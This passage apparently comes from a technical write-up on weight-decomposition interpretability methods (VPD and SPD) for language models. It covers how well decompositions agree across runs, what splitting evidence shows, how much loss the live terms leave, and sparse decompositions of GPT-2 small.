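| Write vectors | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Read vectors | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one terms | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Groups of terms | 0.32 | not reported |

The agreement is well above chance but low. The value for whole terms is lower than for either kind of vector because it is the product of the two vector similarities (0.48 × 0.52 ≈ 0.25). Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's activations agreed much better, at 0.81. Those trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, scored 0.44.

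One possible explanation is that many terms belong to larger blocks that the model uses linearly. As with the identity matrix, two runs would produce the same number of terms for such a block but might produce different terms. The count would then be meaningful even though the individual terms were not. If this fully explained the mismatch between runs, grouping the terms should remove it, but grouping raised the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. The grouping may have been poor, since it received little tuning.

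Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions instead of one correct set of mechanisms. If so, a matrix might still have a definite number of components, provided that all the good decompositions contain about the same number. The experiment that varied the number of available terms is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one set of penalties.

Low agreement also weakens another piece of evidence about splitting, making it less reliable than the flat count. Bushnaq and colleagues counted how many terms in a small decomposition had more than one match in a larger one, where a match meant that two output vectors had a similarity above 0.5. Only 2.7 per cent of VPD's terms had multiple matches in the decomposition with eight times as many available terms, compared with 57 per cent of the latents in the small transcoder. But the average best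 similarity between VPD's output vectors is only 0.48 even between runs of the same size. Many terms may therefore have had no match, which would keep the number of multiple matches low even if terms did split.

### What the live terms leave out

The terms that VPD marks as needed reproduce the model's behaviour fairly closely but not completely, which makes the counts less meaningful.

Removing only the leftover weights and keeping every term raises the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.72. Keeping only the terms with a causal importance above zero, about 205 at each position, raises it to 2.94, a loss the original model reached after 12 per cent of its training. Keeping only terms with an importance above 0.5 raises it to 3.02, which the original model reached after 8 per cent of its training.

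These losses are not unusual for this kind of work. Bushnaq and colleagues compare them with the loss from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents, trained on a single layer of GPT-4. Inserting that autoencoder into GPT-4 gave the loss expected of a model trained with about 10 per cent of GPT-4's training compute. The comparison is rough because the two models may differ in how efficiently they used training compute.

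The count of 205 terms per position is for an approximate version of the model. A more accurate version would presumably need more terms at each position, although these might come from the existing live terms and leave the total number of live terms unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that importance is a matter of degree, and suggest training a function that ranks terms so that readers can choose how much accuracy to trade for a shorter description. Each choice would give a different number of active components.

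Deliberately chosen removals do much more damage. After 320 steps of optimisation, the divergence from the original model was 40, compared with about 67 when Bushnaq and colleagues set all the decomposed matrices to zero. If a stricter decomposition had to mark more terms as needed, the numbers of active and live terms could both rise.

### Other language models

Bushnaq and colleagues report the same flat count in every model they decomposed with SPD or VPD, including a two-layer language model trained on simple stories. That model's components were cleaner, although its training text covers a much narrower range.

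Larger models have so far provided little evidence about component counts. *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints* contains decompositions of GPT-2 small that write a matrix as the product of a read matrix and a write matrix, both with many entries set to zero. Each coordinate between the two corresponds to a rank-one term that researchers can remove. For one matrix that carries neuron outputs back to the residual stream, setting half the entries to zero raised the prediction loss by only 0.0009, and setting three quarters to zero raised it by 0.008. The read and write vectors can therefore be sparse without raising the loss much. But enough rank-one terms can reproduce any matrix exactly, so we can't infer from a small increase in loss how many of the coordinates have separate functions.
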